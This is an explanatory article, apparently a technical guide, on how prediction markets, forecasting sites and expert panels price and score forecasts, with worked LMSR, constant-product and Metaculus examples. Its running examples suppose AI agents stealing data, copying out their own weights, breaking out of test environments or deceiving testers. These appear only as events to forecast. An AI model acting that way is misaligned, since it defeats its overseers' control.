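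*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) gives a shortcut to these figures by stating the rule in terms of probabilities alone. A trader who moves an outcome's probability from *p* to *p*′ gains *b* ln(*p*′/*p*) if that outcome occurs. For Ana this is 100 ln(0.30/0.10) = 109.86 on a Yes and 100 ln(0.70/0.90) = −25.13 on a No.

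She would do worse by stopping anywhere else:

| Price at which Ana stops | Shares | Cost | Profit she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.1 | $11.78 | $12.55 |
| 30% | 135.0 | $25.13 | $15.37 |
| 40% | 179.2 | $40.55 | $13.21 |
| 50% | 219.7 | $58.78 | $7.14 |

The organiser funds these profits, but its possible loss is limited. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, describe the market as a chain of forecasts, with each trader replacing the current probability. After the outcome, each trader receives the score of their own forecast and pays the score of the one they replaced. The payments between traders cancel out, so the organiser pays only the difference between the scores of the last forecast and the opening one. With two outcomes that start at even odds, the loss cannot exceed *b* ln 2, or $69.31 when *b* is 100, however many people trade. A different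 opening price changes that limit.

The formula also handles questions with many outcomes. Gensyn's *Delphi LMSR technical report* (2025) describes using it for bets on which of several AI models will win an evaluation, where each model has its own share and all the prices sum to 1. Sun and colleagues also let people bet on combinations of outcomes, or on one outcome given another. For example, someone could bet on whether an agent will steal data *if* its developer releases it without monitoring, and would neither gain nor lose if the developer kept the monitoring. Twenty related yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, which is about the limit for software that lists them all. Sun and colleagues avoid listing every combination by storing only the links between questions that directly affect each other.

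### The constant-product rule

Manifold's automated market maker started from a simpler formula, which cryptocurrency exchanges also use. The market maker holds a pool of *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, and every trade must leave the product *yn* unchanged. Here *y* and *n* count the shares in the pool, not the shares sold as in Hanson's formula. The price of Yes is *n*/(*y* + *n*).

With 100 shares of each kind, the product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. Ben bets $20 on Yes, and the trade has three steps.

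1. The market maker turns his $20 into 20 Yes and 20 No shares, since a pair is always worth $1, and adds them to the pool. It now holds 120 of each.
2. To restore the product, the pool must fall to 10,000/120 = 83.3 Yes shares. Ben receives the other 36.7.
3. The new price is 120/(83.3 + 120), or about 59%.

Ben pays an average of 54.5 cents a share, which is between the old price and the new one. If the answer is Yes, the pool is worth $83.33, and whoever funded it with $100 has lost $16.67, which is Ben's profit. If the answer is No, the pool is worth $120.

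A small bet can move the price a lot when the pool is small. In a smaller example from Manifold Markets, the pool holds 3 Yes and 2 No shares, so the price is 40%, and a $1 bet on Yes raises it to 60%. Manifold's own version, Maniswap, modifies the formula to make better use of the money in the pool.

For Ben's bet the two formulas hardly differ. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* = 100 and a price of 50%, his $20 would also have bought about 36.7 shares and moved the price to 59%. They differ more near the extremes. Pushing the price from 50% to 99% costs $391 under the logarithmic rule and $895 with the constant product. The organiser can lose at most $69 under the logarithmic rule and the whole $100 with the constant product. The constant product therefore makes it harder for one trader to push the price of an unlikely event, such as an agent copying out its own weights, to 99%, whether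 that trader is just enthusiastic or has proof.

### Order books and automated market makers compared

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for choosing between an automated market maker and an order book. The market maker is worth its cost while counterparties are scarce, and the order book becomes the better choice once enough traders arrive to quote their own prices. Polymarket's history fits this rule. But the rule is about the cost of trading, and an organiser who wants a forecast also needs to know which design brings hidden information into the price.

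Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, modelled that problem mathematically, with the same event traded both in an order book and through a logarithmic market maker. Suppose a contract stands at 50% and some traders are about to learn news that will move the true chance to either 70% or 30%. A market maker in the order book has to post offers before the news and cannot withdraw them. If she offers to sell Yes at 60 cents and the news is good, informed traders pay her 60 cents for a contract now worth 70. To avoid such losses, she must sell at no less than 70 cents and buy at no more than 30. Informed traders then have no reason to trade with her, so the midpoint stays at 50% whatever they know.

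The informed traders go to the automated market maker instead. With *b* = 100 and no fee, they buy Yes until the price reaches 70%, and expect to make $8.23 in total. The organiser expects to lose that amount in exchange for a price that reflects the news. In the model, the order book's makers earn their money from a different group, people who overpay for a side because they misjudge the odds.

Trading data give this some support. Zang and colleagues examined 738,393 trades in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts over about a day. Regular market makers earned 91.4% of their profit by holding contracts until settlement and the rest by buying and selling before it. This would be expected if they profit from other people's mistakes rather than from the gap between bid and ask. But a five-minute bet on bitcoin differs greatly from a question about AI agents, and none of the data includes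 an automated market maker, so the central claim, that informed traders prefer the formula, remains untested.

The model also leaves out the ability to change an offer, which is what makes order books attractive. Zang and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to rank the two designs. Zang and Andrade work at Gensyn, which runs the Delphi market and so has a commercial interest in how people view automated market makers.

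Whether the news is public or private seems to me­an more here than the model allows.

When a company publishes an incident report, traders with offers in an order book can withdraw them at once, but an automated market maker keeps its old price until somebody trades. With *b* = 100, the first reader to trade can raise the price from 10% to 95% and make $225 if the answer is Yes. The organiser has then paid for news that everyone would have had an hour later. When the evidence is in a company's internal logs, the organiser is paying for information that the public could not have found elsewhere. Automated market makers therefore suit small questions about undisclosed conduct, if the organiser is willing to pay insiders and can exclude those able to cause the event.

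A single formula also suits questions with many outcomes. On an order-book exchange, "which company will have the best model?" is a set of separate yes-or-no contracts. Zang and colleagues rebuilt 16,036 such sets from Polymarket's records and found that buying Yes on every outcome cost more than the guaranteed $1 payout. The excess grew by about 4 cents each time the number of outcomes doubled, assuming they used the natural logarithm. Almost all of the growth came from the markup on each contract. It disappeared when they counted only contracts whose latest trades were for at least 100 shares, so it mainly affects thinly traded contracts, which are common in AI markets.

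Gensyn has tried to avoid both the subsidy and the need for counterparties. Its *Building Delphi* describes a dynamic pari-mutuel rule, in which the losing bets fund the winners' payouts, as at a racetrack, while a formula quotes prices throughout. The market's creator can lose only part of an initial deposit. But later bets change what a winning share pays, so its price is harder to read as a probability than the price of a contract that pays a fixed $1.

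### Why an honest forecast scores best

Forecasting sites don't use trading, so they need a scoring rule that gives people the highest expected score when they report what they really believe. One obvious rule, awarding points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, doesn't do this. If Ana believes an event has a 30% chance and reports *q*, she expects 0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*) = 0.7 − 0.4*q* points, which is highest when she reports zero.

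The logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, corrects this. If Ana believes *p* and reports *q*, she expects

*S*(*q*) = *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this function is

*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

The slope is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it, so the expected score is highest only when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and the Brier score is also proper.

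The same proof explains why Ana's trading profits in the table peaked at 30%. Under Hanson's rule, her expected profit is *b* times the difference between the expected score of the price she sets and the expected score of the price before her trade.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the point with the chance of rolling a six on a fair die. If forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, one who says 5% averages 0.80 points and one who gives the true 17% averages only 0.72. Under the logarithmic score, the averages are −0.54 and −0.45, so the true probability scores higher.

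The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes severely. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. For rare AI behaviour, the useful disagreement may be between 1% and 0.1%, but a forecaster gains little from making that distinction on a single question, and Metaculus doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1%.

### When a false report can still pay

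The proof assumes that Ana reports once and that her report does not affect what she can earn later. In a public market, she can trade as often as she likes, and other people watch the price.

Return to the market at 10%, with *b* = 100 and Ana's belief at 30%. Instead of buying Yes, she first buys No until the price falls to 5%, a trade on which she expects to lose $17.01. What happens next depends on Ben:

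| Ben's response | Ana then buys Yes up to 30% | Her expected total |
|---|---|---|
| He does nothing | She expects $32.38 on this trade | $15.37 |
| He takes her trade as evidence and sells down to 3% | She expects $46.24 | $29.23 |
| He doubts it and buys back up to 10% | She expects $15.37 | −$1.64 |

The bluff nearly doubles her profit if Ben believes her, and she loses nothing if he ignores the market. She does worse only if somebody else knows enough to correct the price before she returns, and a market on an obscure AI question may not have such a person.

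Ghoneim and Williamson list the ways traders can manipulate such a market, which are delaying a report, making a false one, and misleading other traders through repeated trades or rumours outside the market. They show that traders can safely be honest only under three conditions. Traders must report in an order fixed beforehand. Each may report only once and may influence the others only through that report. Each must also assume that learning from the others will not lower their own expected payoff. Public exchanges don't fix the order of reports or limit traders to one each. Ghoneim and Williamson also design markets that reward honesty without these conditions, but these designs raise the organiser's greatest possible loss.

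Someone who only wants to mislead the public may accept a loss. If the price starts at the true chance of 10%, pushing it to 30% costs $25.13, with an expected loss of $11.63. Anyone who knows the true chance can expect to earn that $11.63 by pushing the price back. In a busy market, this profit attracts traders who correct the price, but in a deserted one, a misleading probability can stay on display for about $25. An order book can cost even less to distort. In the example above, a single offer to buy one contract at 39 cents would move the midpoint from 37% to 39.5%, and the bidder would risk only 39 cents.

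### How Metaculus combines forecasts and scores them

Metaculus calculates its community prediction from each member's latest forecast. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, gives forecast number *i* a weight proportional to e^√*i*, and takes the weighted median, the value with equal total weight on either side.

Suppose five people forecast the data theft at 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%, in that order, and the last two replied after news of a suspicious incident. The ordinary median is 10%. The weights are 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 9.4, which add up to 29.2, so the weighted median is the forecast at which the running total passes half of that, 14.6. The three lowest forecasts have a combined weight of 12.5, and the next one brings the total to 19.9, so the community prediction is 30%.

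When *N* people have taken part, about √*N* members have to forecast or update to change the result substantially. On the question about the theft of OpenAI's weights, which had 14 forecasters, the four newest forecasts would outweigh the other ten. This makes the result responsive, but four careless or dishonest members could set it. With 400 forecasters, it would take about 20 members.

By default, Metaculus also leaves bots out of the calculation and removes old forecasts. A forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the member confirms it, so on a question that runs for a year, members have to return about every five weeks. This helps with AI questions, where a forecast from before the latest model release may no longer reflect what its author thinks.

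Members receive two main scores, both based on the logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a 50% guess. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × (1 + log₂ *q*), where *q* is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. Someone who believes 80% can expect +28 from forecasting 80%, but only +21 from forecasting 90% and −34 from forecasting 99%.

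The Peer score compares a member with everyone else on the question. It is 100 times the difference between the member's logarithmic score and the average of the others' scores. If three people say 80%, 60% and 20% and the answer is Yes, their Peer scores are about +84, +41 and −124, which sum to zero apart from rounding. A member can therefore score well on a hard question by being less wrong than the others.

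Both scores are averages over the whole time the question was due to stay open. In an example from Metaculus, someone makes no forecast on the first day of a five-day question, then says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The answer is Yes, and the daily Baseline scores of 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68 average +27. Time without a forecast counts as zero, which gives people who expect a positive score a reason to start early.

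A question with a deadline, such as whether an agent will steal data by December, can end early only with a Yes. If the theft comes to light after a tenth of the period, the remaining nine tenths count as zero in the average, so someone who said 95% from the start receives about 9 points instead of 93. This encourages honest forecasts. If Metaculus averaged only over the days before the theft, early forecasts would count for much more when the answer was Yes than when it was No, and members would gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts towards the deadline.

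Tournament prizes slightly weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Each member's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and a negative total pays nothing. Suppose honest forecasts would guarantee Ana a total of 10, while exaggerated ones would give her either 18 or 0 with equal probability. Exaggerating lowers her average total to 9, but it raises her expected prize because the average square rises from 100 to 162. Metaculus considers the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then evens out. A tournament on AI behaviour may not have enough of them, since a dozen questions could all depend on how one company's next model behaves, and a member could gamble on all of them at once. Metaculus can reduce the problem by giving closely related questions less weight.

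Unlike an exchange, Metaculus can also cancel a question without having to decide who gets the money. For example, nobody had a practical way to establish a No for a question on whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023, so Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous and left it unscored. Many questions about undisclosed AI conduct have the same flaw. Members can also forecast conditional pairs, giving the chance of one event if another happens and the chance if it does not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

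### Asking a panel of experts

The organiser of a survey panel chooses its members and asks them every question, whereas traders and Metaculus members choose which questions to answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a survey, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It recruits experts on AI or its effects, including computer scientists, staff at AI companies, economists and policy specialists. For comparison, it also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The panel answers sets of questions at regular intervals. Some are about measurable progress, such as scores on difficult mathematics problems, and others are about the use of AI at work or its wider effects on society. Participants give probabilities or ranges of values and explain their reasoning.

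Unlike a one-off poll, a repeated survey returns to the same people, so if the median rises, some of them have changed their minds. On an exchange, the price can rise merely because different people are trading. The experts' written reasons also let a reader see whether two who both say 20% expect the same thing to happen.

However, a panel's answers depend heavily on who is recruited. A panel with more company staff may give different answers from one with more economists, and an outsider who thinks both are wrong can't profit from it. Sun and colleagues point out that traders choose the subjects they think they know best and gain influence as their assets grow. On a panel, a computer vision researcher has to give an opinion on agents that steal data, and that opinion counts as much as a security researcher's.

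A plain survey also gives respondents no incentive to be honest. Someone who works for an AI company might understate a danger, and a campaigner might overstate it. Organisers can reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule on questions that resolve soon, but not on a question about 2040. Using the median instead of the average offers some protection. In a panel of eight, one member who says 60% instead of an honest 10% raises the average by more than 6 percentage points, but raises the median no further than the midpoint of the next two forecasts above it.

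### Matching the method to the question

| | Order book | Automated market maker | Scored forecasts | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the organiser | Little or no subsidy | A subsidy with a known maximum | Prizes and staff | Recruitment and the experts' time |
| With few participants | Wide gaps, or no price | Always a price, though perhaps one person's opinion | A median that a few recent forecasts can decide | Little affected, since the organiser invites people |
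| Speed of updating | Seconds, if market makers are watching | As soon as one person trades | When about √*N* members respond | At the next survey |
| Openness to false reports | Small orders can shift the midpoint, but others profit by correcting it | Bluffs can pay if others believe them | Lies cost points, but contest prizes can reward exaggeration | Lies cost nothing, but the median limits their effect |

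Leaderboard questions are best traded on an order book. The evidence is public, the answer is known on a set date, and traders have already put millions of dollars into such contracts, so the organiser doesn't need to pay for liquidity.

An automated market maker is better suited to a closed group that has evidence outsiders lack. A company could let its staff bet on whether its next agent will break out of a test environment before release. Twenty such questions with *b* = 100 and even opening odds would cost the company at most $1,386. The engineers who run the test would have to stay out of the market, since they could bring about the outcome. The company would also need to treat an early jump in the price as a possible bluff.

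Scored forecasts are the most practical choice for most public questions about how AI systems behave. They can produce a probability from a dozen people's forecasts, they don't tie up anyone's money while investigators look for evidence, and they let the site cancel a question it cannot settle fairly. The organiser should publish the number of forecasters and the date of the latest forecasts next to the median, because the median may reflect only a handful of people's forecasts.

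An expert panel suits questions that won't be answered for many years or are too broad for a contract, such as whether AI systems will commonly deceive the people who test them. Few traders would lock up money until 2040 for a small profit, and a forecasting site cannot reward accuracy until the question resolves. The organiser can at least add a few questions that resolve within a year and report how each group of experts scored on them.

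## Setting the opening price

The opening price is the probability that a market shows before anyone has traded. An automated market maker needs one because its formula must give the first trader a price. In a busy market, traders soon replace it with their own estimate. If a question about AI behaviour attracts only a dozen small bets, the opening price can still strongly influence the probability that people quote months later.

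### Where the first price comes from

On an order-book exchange, the first trade sets the opening price. According to Polymarket's *How are prices calculated*, a new contract starts with no shares and no odds, and the first price appears when two people's offers add up to $1. When the gap between bid and ask is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade instead of the midpoint. On a neglected contract, the price of the first trade can therefore stay on display until somebody else trades.

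One of those two may be a professional. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program*, which took effect in March 2024, required participating firms to quote prices in designated contracts during set hours. A professional may also have copied the price from another exchange. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (Shabashev, 2025) describes how this works. Suppose Yes costs 51 cents on Polymarket. A market maker on a new exchange offers to buy No at 48 cents and, as soon as someone sells, buys Yes on Polymarket. If Polymarket's price hasn't moved, the pair costs 99 cents and will pay $1. The new exchange's first price is then based on Polymarket's, so the agreement between them isn't independent evidence. The method needs an equivalent contract elsewhere, and most questions about AI behaviour won't have one.

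Manifold's rules for opening probabilities have changed several times, and old help pages remain online. Grugett's *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets’ Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system* describes the original pari-mutuel system, in which creators chose the opening probability. Creators still had to choose one under Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (2022), which also set a creation fee of M$50 in play money to subsidise trading. By July 2025, the website was steering creators towards 50%. In *Keep giving market creators more tools* (2025), a user complained that a question that belonged at 71% had to open at 50%, and that its creator then had to bet it up. People who create markets through software can still choose the opening probability, which must be between 1% and 99% for a yes-or-no market, according to a February 2026 copy of Manifold's programming documentation.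 A Manifold question at exactly 50% may therefore show the website's default rather than anyone's opinion.

Betting is an awkward way for a creator to set the opening price. Without fees, moving a M$50 market from 50% to 71% takes a bet of about M$28. If the answer is Yes, that bet earns M$18, which comes out of the creator's own subsidy. If nobody else trades, the creator ends up with the same balance they started with, after tying up M$78 instead of M$50. Another trader could also buy the cheap Yes shares before the creator does.

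Questions with several answers usually open with equal prices, so a question listing three companies starts each at 33%, and one listing ten starts each at 10%. Adding an implausible company lowers the opening price of all the others. Metaculus has no opening price, because its community prediction consists only of members' forecasts.

### What the organiser can lose

Under the logarithmic rule, the organiser loses most when traders push the price of the actual outcome all the way to certainty. If the market opens at *p*₀, that greatest loss is

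*b* ln(1/*p*₀) if the event happens, and *b* ln(1/(1 − *p*₀)) if it does not.

The table gives the losses for *b* = 100. The last column is the average of the two losses, weighted by their probabilities, assuming the opening price is the true chance.

| Opening price | Greatest loss if the event happens | Greatest loss if it does not | Average if the opening price is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69.3 | $69.3 | $69.3 |
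| 30% | $120.4 | $35.7 | $61.1 |
| 10% | $230.3 | $10.5 | $32.5 |
| 1% | $460.5 | $1.0 | $5.6 |

Opening at 50% gives the smallest worst-case loss, which suits an organiser with a strict budget. For rare events, though, it usually loses more on average than opening lower. If the true chance is 10%, opening at 10% instead of 50% halves the average loss. Opening at 10% has the lower average loss whenever the true chance is below about 27%.

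The opening price also affects what the organiser's subsidy pays for. Suppose everyone, including the organiser, already believes that an agent has a 10% chance of breaking out of its test environment. If the market opens at 50%, traders can buy No until the price reaches 10%, and on their own estimate they expect to gain $36.81. The organiser pays them for information it already had, and most of the money goes to whoever trades first. If the market opens at 10%, that subsidy is still available to reward someone who learns something new.

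### Opening a share pool away from 50%

Setting the opening price of a constant-product pool can leave the organiser with an unintended bet. Shabashev gives the example of an organiser who has $100 and wants to open at 33%. The $100 becomes 100 Yes and 100 No shares. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total, so the pool must hold 100 Yes and 50 No shares, because 50/150 is one third. The organiser keeps the other 50 No shares, which are a bet against the event, and traders can't use them.

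The pool wastes more of the subsidy as the opening price moves away from 50%. With a $100 subsidy and an opening price of 10%, the pool takes 100 Yes shares and 11.1 No shares. The 88.9 No shares left over are worth $80 at that price, so only $20 of the subsidy supports trading. At an opening price of 1%, only $2 does. Many markets on AI behaviour milestones should open at low prices like these.

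Manifold solved this for yes-or-no markets by weighting the two kinds of share. Every trade must now keep

*y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*) = *k*

where *y* and *n* are the Yes and No shares in the pool, *k* is a constant, and *p* is a weight that equals the chosen opening probability. The price of Yes becomes

*P* = *pn* / (*pn* + (1 − *p*)*y*)

When *y* and *n* are equal, they cancel out and *P* equals *p*. The organiser can therefore put in all 100 Yes and all 100 No shares and open at any probability by choosing *p*.

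For example, suppose Ben bets $10 on Yes in a market that opens at 10%. In the weighted pool, his $10 raises both holdings to 110. The pool then gives him 67.6 Yes shares, leaving 42.4, which restores *k* and raises the price to 22%. The unweighted pool, which starts with 11.1 No shares, gives him only 57.4 Yes shares, and the price rises to 29%.

The organiser can lose at most the whole subsidy, whatever the opening price. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* explains that the amount the organiser gets back depends on how far the price has moved since they paid in. For a $100 subsidy, if the price ends at 2% and the answer is No, the organiser gets back $84 after opening at 10%, but only $14 after opening at 50%. If the price ends at 98% and the answer is Yes, an organiser who opened at 10% gets back 42 cents.

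The weight can also change when someone adds money later. Suppose a pool that opened at 50% holds 150 Yes and 66.7 No shares, so its price is about 31%. If the weight stayed at 0.5, adding 100 of each would move the price towards 50%. Changing the weight to 0.4 keeps the price where it was and uses all of the new money.

Manifold fixes the weight at 0.5 when a question has more than two answers, such as which company's agent will be first to do something. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a post by the user Eliza, describes a market with three answers that traders had moved to 80%, 10% and 10%. Adding M$1,000 raised the value of the pool by only M$377, because Manifold discarded 778 Yes shares in the leading answer, worth about M$623. She doesn't show the full calculation, but several creators replied that they had lost money in the same way. Another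 user added M$5,500 about half an hour before his market resolved and lost at least M$3,000, by her estimate. Part of that loss occurred because Manifold releases new subsidy gradually, and on these markets it discarded whatever it had not yet released. It is therefore safer for creators of such questions to provide the whole subsidy at the start.

### How a shared belief of 10% becomes a price of 30%

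Suppose ten people follow a question about whether an AI agent will copy out its own weights this year. Each believes the chance is 10% and won't change their mind. The market uses the logarithmic rule with *b* = 100 and opens at 50%. A "No" share starts at 50 cents and they think it is worth 90 cents, so they all buy, but each will risk only $5 on the question.

When traders spend *m* dollars on No, the price of Yes falls from *p*₀ to *p*₀e^(−*m*/*b*). The ten people's $50 buys 83.2 No shares and lowers the price of Yes to 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or 30.3%. They would have needed $160.94 to lower it to 10%.

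| Total bet on No | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| $0 | 50% |
| $25 | 39% |
| $50 | 30% |
| $100 | 18% |
| $150 | 11% |
| $160.94 | 10% |

A journalist who quotes this market will report that the crowd sees a 30% chance, although every member of the crowd would say 10% if asked. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the formula and the shortage of money. It would be just as large if the traders were programs that ignored the opening price when forming their estimates. (Whether people also change their beliefs after seeing such a number is a question for experiments.)

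If the market opens at 10%, none of the ten traders expects to profit from a trade, so the price stays at 10%. That price is correct only because the organiser guessed correctly. With no trades, the 10% is the organiser's opinion. It provides some evidence about the crowd's view only if anyone who disagreed would have noticed the market and had money to bet.

An opening price of 10% can also be wrong. If the ten people had believed the probability was 80%, their $50 would have raised the price only to 45%. When *b* = 100 and traders have $50 in total to spend, a market that opens at 50% must end between 30% and 70%, and one that opens at 10% must end between 6% and 45%.

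For rare events, correcting an opening price that is too high takes much more money than correcting one that is too low. Traders who believe the probability is 10% need $160.94 to bring the price down to that level from 50%, but only $9.53 to bring it up from 1%. This is because a No share on a rare event costs nearly a dollar and a Yes share costs a few cents.

Manifold's rule gives similar results. A $50 bet on No moves the price from 50% to 31% in a pool with a $100 subsidy, and from 50% to 20% in a pool with a $50 subsidy. A larger subsidy can therefore leave the price further from what traders believe if it does not attract more traders.

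Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in *Makers or Takers* and found that prices became more accurate as closing approached. But Kalshi has an order book, and much of the improvement may come from news, so the study doesn't establish how quickly traders correct an organiser's bad opening price.

### When the opening price survives unlimited trading

The gap can remain even if the ten people keep coming back with more money. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) modelled this case in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*. Each trader in their model has a fixed belief, dislikes risk, and returns to the market maker indefinitely. The market maker also has a belief, which is the opening price. They prove that the price settles, and that under the logarithmic rule it settles at a weighted geometric mean of everyone's beliefs, including the market maker's.

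For a yes-or-no question on which all traders agree, the result is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No:

final odds = (opening odds)^*w* × (traders' odds)^(1−*w*), with *w* = *b*/(*b* + *T*)

*T* is the traders' combined risk tolerance in dollars. Someone with a tolerance of $10 would just about accept a coin toss that wins $10 or loses $5. If all ten traders have this tolerance, *T* is 100, and *w* is one half when *b* is 100. The opening odds are 1, the traders' odds are 1/9, and the final odds are 1/3, which is a price of 25%. The traders have spent $69 and could spend more, but each extra No share adds to what they would lose if the agent copied out its weights, so they stop when the expected profit no longer makes up for that risk.

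The price gets closer to their belief as *T* grows, settling at 16% when *T* is 300 and at 12% when *T* is 900. If the market opens at 10%, the two beliefs are the same and the price is 10% for any *b* and *T*.

Under the logarithmic rule, the order in which people trade does not affect the final price if they have this kind of caution. Yu and colleagues also studied people who take larger risks when they have more money, and found that both wealth and order can then affect the final price. In one example with three outcomes and two traders, whose initial wealth was 8 and 12, the first outcome ended at 44% when one trader started and at 48% when the other did. The effect of order becomes negligible as the number of traders grows.

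The market maker's wealth also affects the final price in this version. When Yu and colleagues raised that wealth from 5 to 100 in simulations with 50 traders, the price moved steadily towards the market maker's own belief of one third. A more cautious market maker had less influence.

Manifold's weighted pool corresponds to one case of this model, with the subsidy as the market maker's wealth. Suppose the subsidy is $100, the market opens at 50%, and traders with a total of $900 and the corresponding attitude to risk believe the probability is 10%. The model gives 12.7%, below the wealth-weighted average of 14%, because the market maker has less influence the further the traders' consensus is from the opening probability.

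These results assume that people keep returning indefinitely and never learn from each other's trades. On an obscure AI question, most people bet once and leave, so the opening price will often have more influence than the formula implies. If traders instead had plenty of money and no fear of risk, each would move the price all the way to their own belief. The first trade would then remove the opening price's influence, but the price would only ever reflect the latest trader's opinion.

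### Choosing the opening price and the subsidy

An organiser needs a reasonable estimate before the market opens and a subsidy that lets traders correct it. Suppose a company wants its staff to bet on whether its next AI agent will break out of its test environment before release.

1. Work out a base rate from comparable cases. If one of the company's last ten agents broke out, the rate is 10%. With so few cases, a common adjustment is to add one success and one failure, which gives 2/12, or 17%. If none of the ten had broken out, the adjusted figure would be 8%, which is safer than opening near zero. A rate for a different period needs converting. For instance, a 10% chance each quarter is about a 34% chance over a year if the quarters are independent.

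2. Hold a sealed poll. Several people who know the subject each send in a probability before seeing anyone else's, and the organiser takes the median. The poll can use recent knowledge that a base rate misses, such as a change in the agent's permissions. Anyone who plans to trade has a reason to lie, though. If Ana believes 10% and persuades the organiser to open at 50%, she can expect to make up to $36.81 by buying No. The organiser should poll people who will not trade.

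3. Look for an existing forecast on the same event, with the same deadline and rules of evidence. If many people contributed to it recently, it is probably better than a small poll. The organiser should record its source and date, because the new market will display that number even if nobody trades, and someone may later mistake it for independent confirmation.

4. Choose a price that traders can correct in both directions. If the estimates for a rare event range from 5% to 40%, a figure near the lower end usually works better than the midpoint. With *b* = 100 and $50 of expected bets, a market that opens at 8% can reach either 5% or 40%. One that opens at 20% can't fall below 12%.

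5. Set *b* from the money that traders are likely to bet and the loss that the organiser can bear. Suppose the company opens at 10% and expects $50 of bets. Falling to 5% takes 0.69*b* dollars and rising to 40% takes 0.41*b*, so *b* should be no more than 72. At that level, the company could lose $166 if the agent breaks out. If it can afford only $100, *b* has to be about 43. A small *b* has its own cost, since a single $5 bet on Yes would then move the price from 10% to 20%. With *b* = 100, the same bet would move it to 14%.

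6. Publish the opening price, how the organiser arrived at it, the subsidy, and the amounts bet on each side. A reader who knows that a market opened at 50% with *b* = 100 and has taken only $50 in bets can work out that its price could not have fallen below 30%, whatever the traders believed.

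## Whether the opening price changes what people later believe

Suppose a market on whether an AI agent will copy out its own weights opens at 40% and stands at 30% three months later, while an identical market that opened at 10% stands at 12%. The opening price evidently still matters, but the two prices don't show why. Traders may have had too little money to move the price, as in the thin market where ten people who all believed 10% ended up with a price of 30%. They may have treated the opening price as evidence and sensibly revised their beliefs. Or they may have given it more weight than the information in it justified, which psychologists call anchoring.

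A market's price may stay near its opening value because traders ran out of money to move it or because the opening price anchored their beliefs. The difference matters to anyone who quotes the price. In the first case, the organiser can still learn what the traders think by asking them, but in the second, their answers will be biased towards the opening price too.

### How to tell the explanations apart

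Suppose Ana believes the chance is 10% before she sees that the market price is 40%. If hundreds of informed people had traded it to that level, she should take their views into account. Giving the market's odds and her own equal weight would take her to 21%. If she then learns that a coin toss set the 40% and nobody has traded, she should return to 10%. If she says 14% instead, the extra 4 points are anchoring. Alternatively, her belief could stay at 10% throughout, and the price could still remain near 40% because she had only $5 to bet.

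Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, express the change in belief as

*π*′ = *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*π*

where *π* is the trader's belief before seeing the price *p*, and *π*′ is the belief afterwards. The learning rate *λ* is 0 for someone who ignores the price and 1 for someone who adopts it. A positive *λ* could come from good sense or from anchoring. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change how much information the price carries and see whether *λ* changes with it.

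| Test | Too little money | Sensible use of information | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask traders privately what they believe after seeing the price | Beliefs have not moved | Beliefs have moved towards the price | Beliefs have moved towards the price |
| Tell traders that a coin toss set the opening price | Beliefs were never affected | Beliefs return to where they were | Beliefs stay closer to the price |
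| Give traders more money | The price moves to their original beliefs | The price moves only to their revised beliefs | The price moves only to their revised beliefs |

All three causes can operate in the same market. A record of prices cannot separate them, because each leaves the late price closer to the early one.

### How long a random push lasts

The closest test to date used random bets on markets that were already open. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold to three groups. They bought Yes in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought No in the second until it fell by 5, and placed no bets in the third. They then recorded the price every hour for 30 days and once more after 60. News should affect the groups equally on average, so the price gap between the Yes and No groups measures the effect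 of the bets.

| Time after the bet | Gap between the two groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | None |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The effect was still clearly present at 60 days, when the margin of error was about ±2.6 points. Excluding the 46 markets that had resolved by then, the gap was 5.9 points. Most of the correction came in the first week, with little more in the next three weeks.

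Some markets resisted better than others:

| Feature of the market | Gap after 7 days, where high or present | Gap after 7 days, where low or absent | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.056 |
| Total volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.191 |
| Volume in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |

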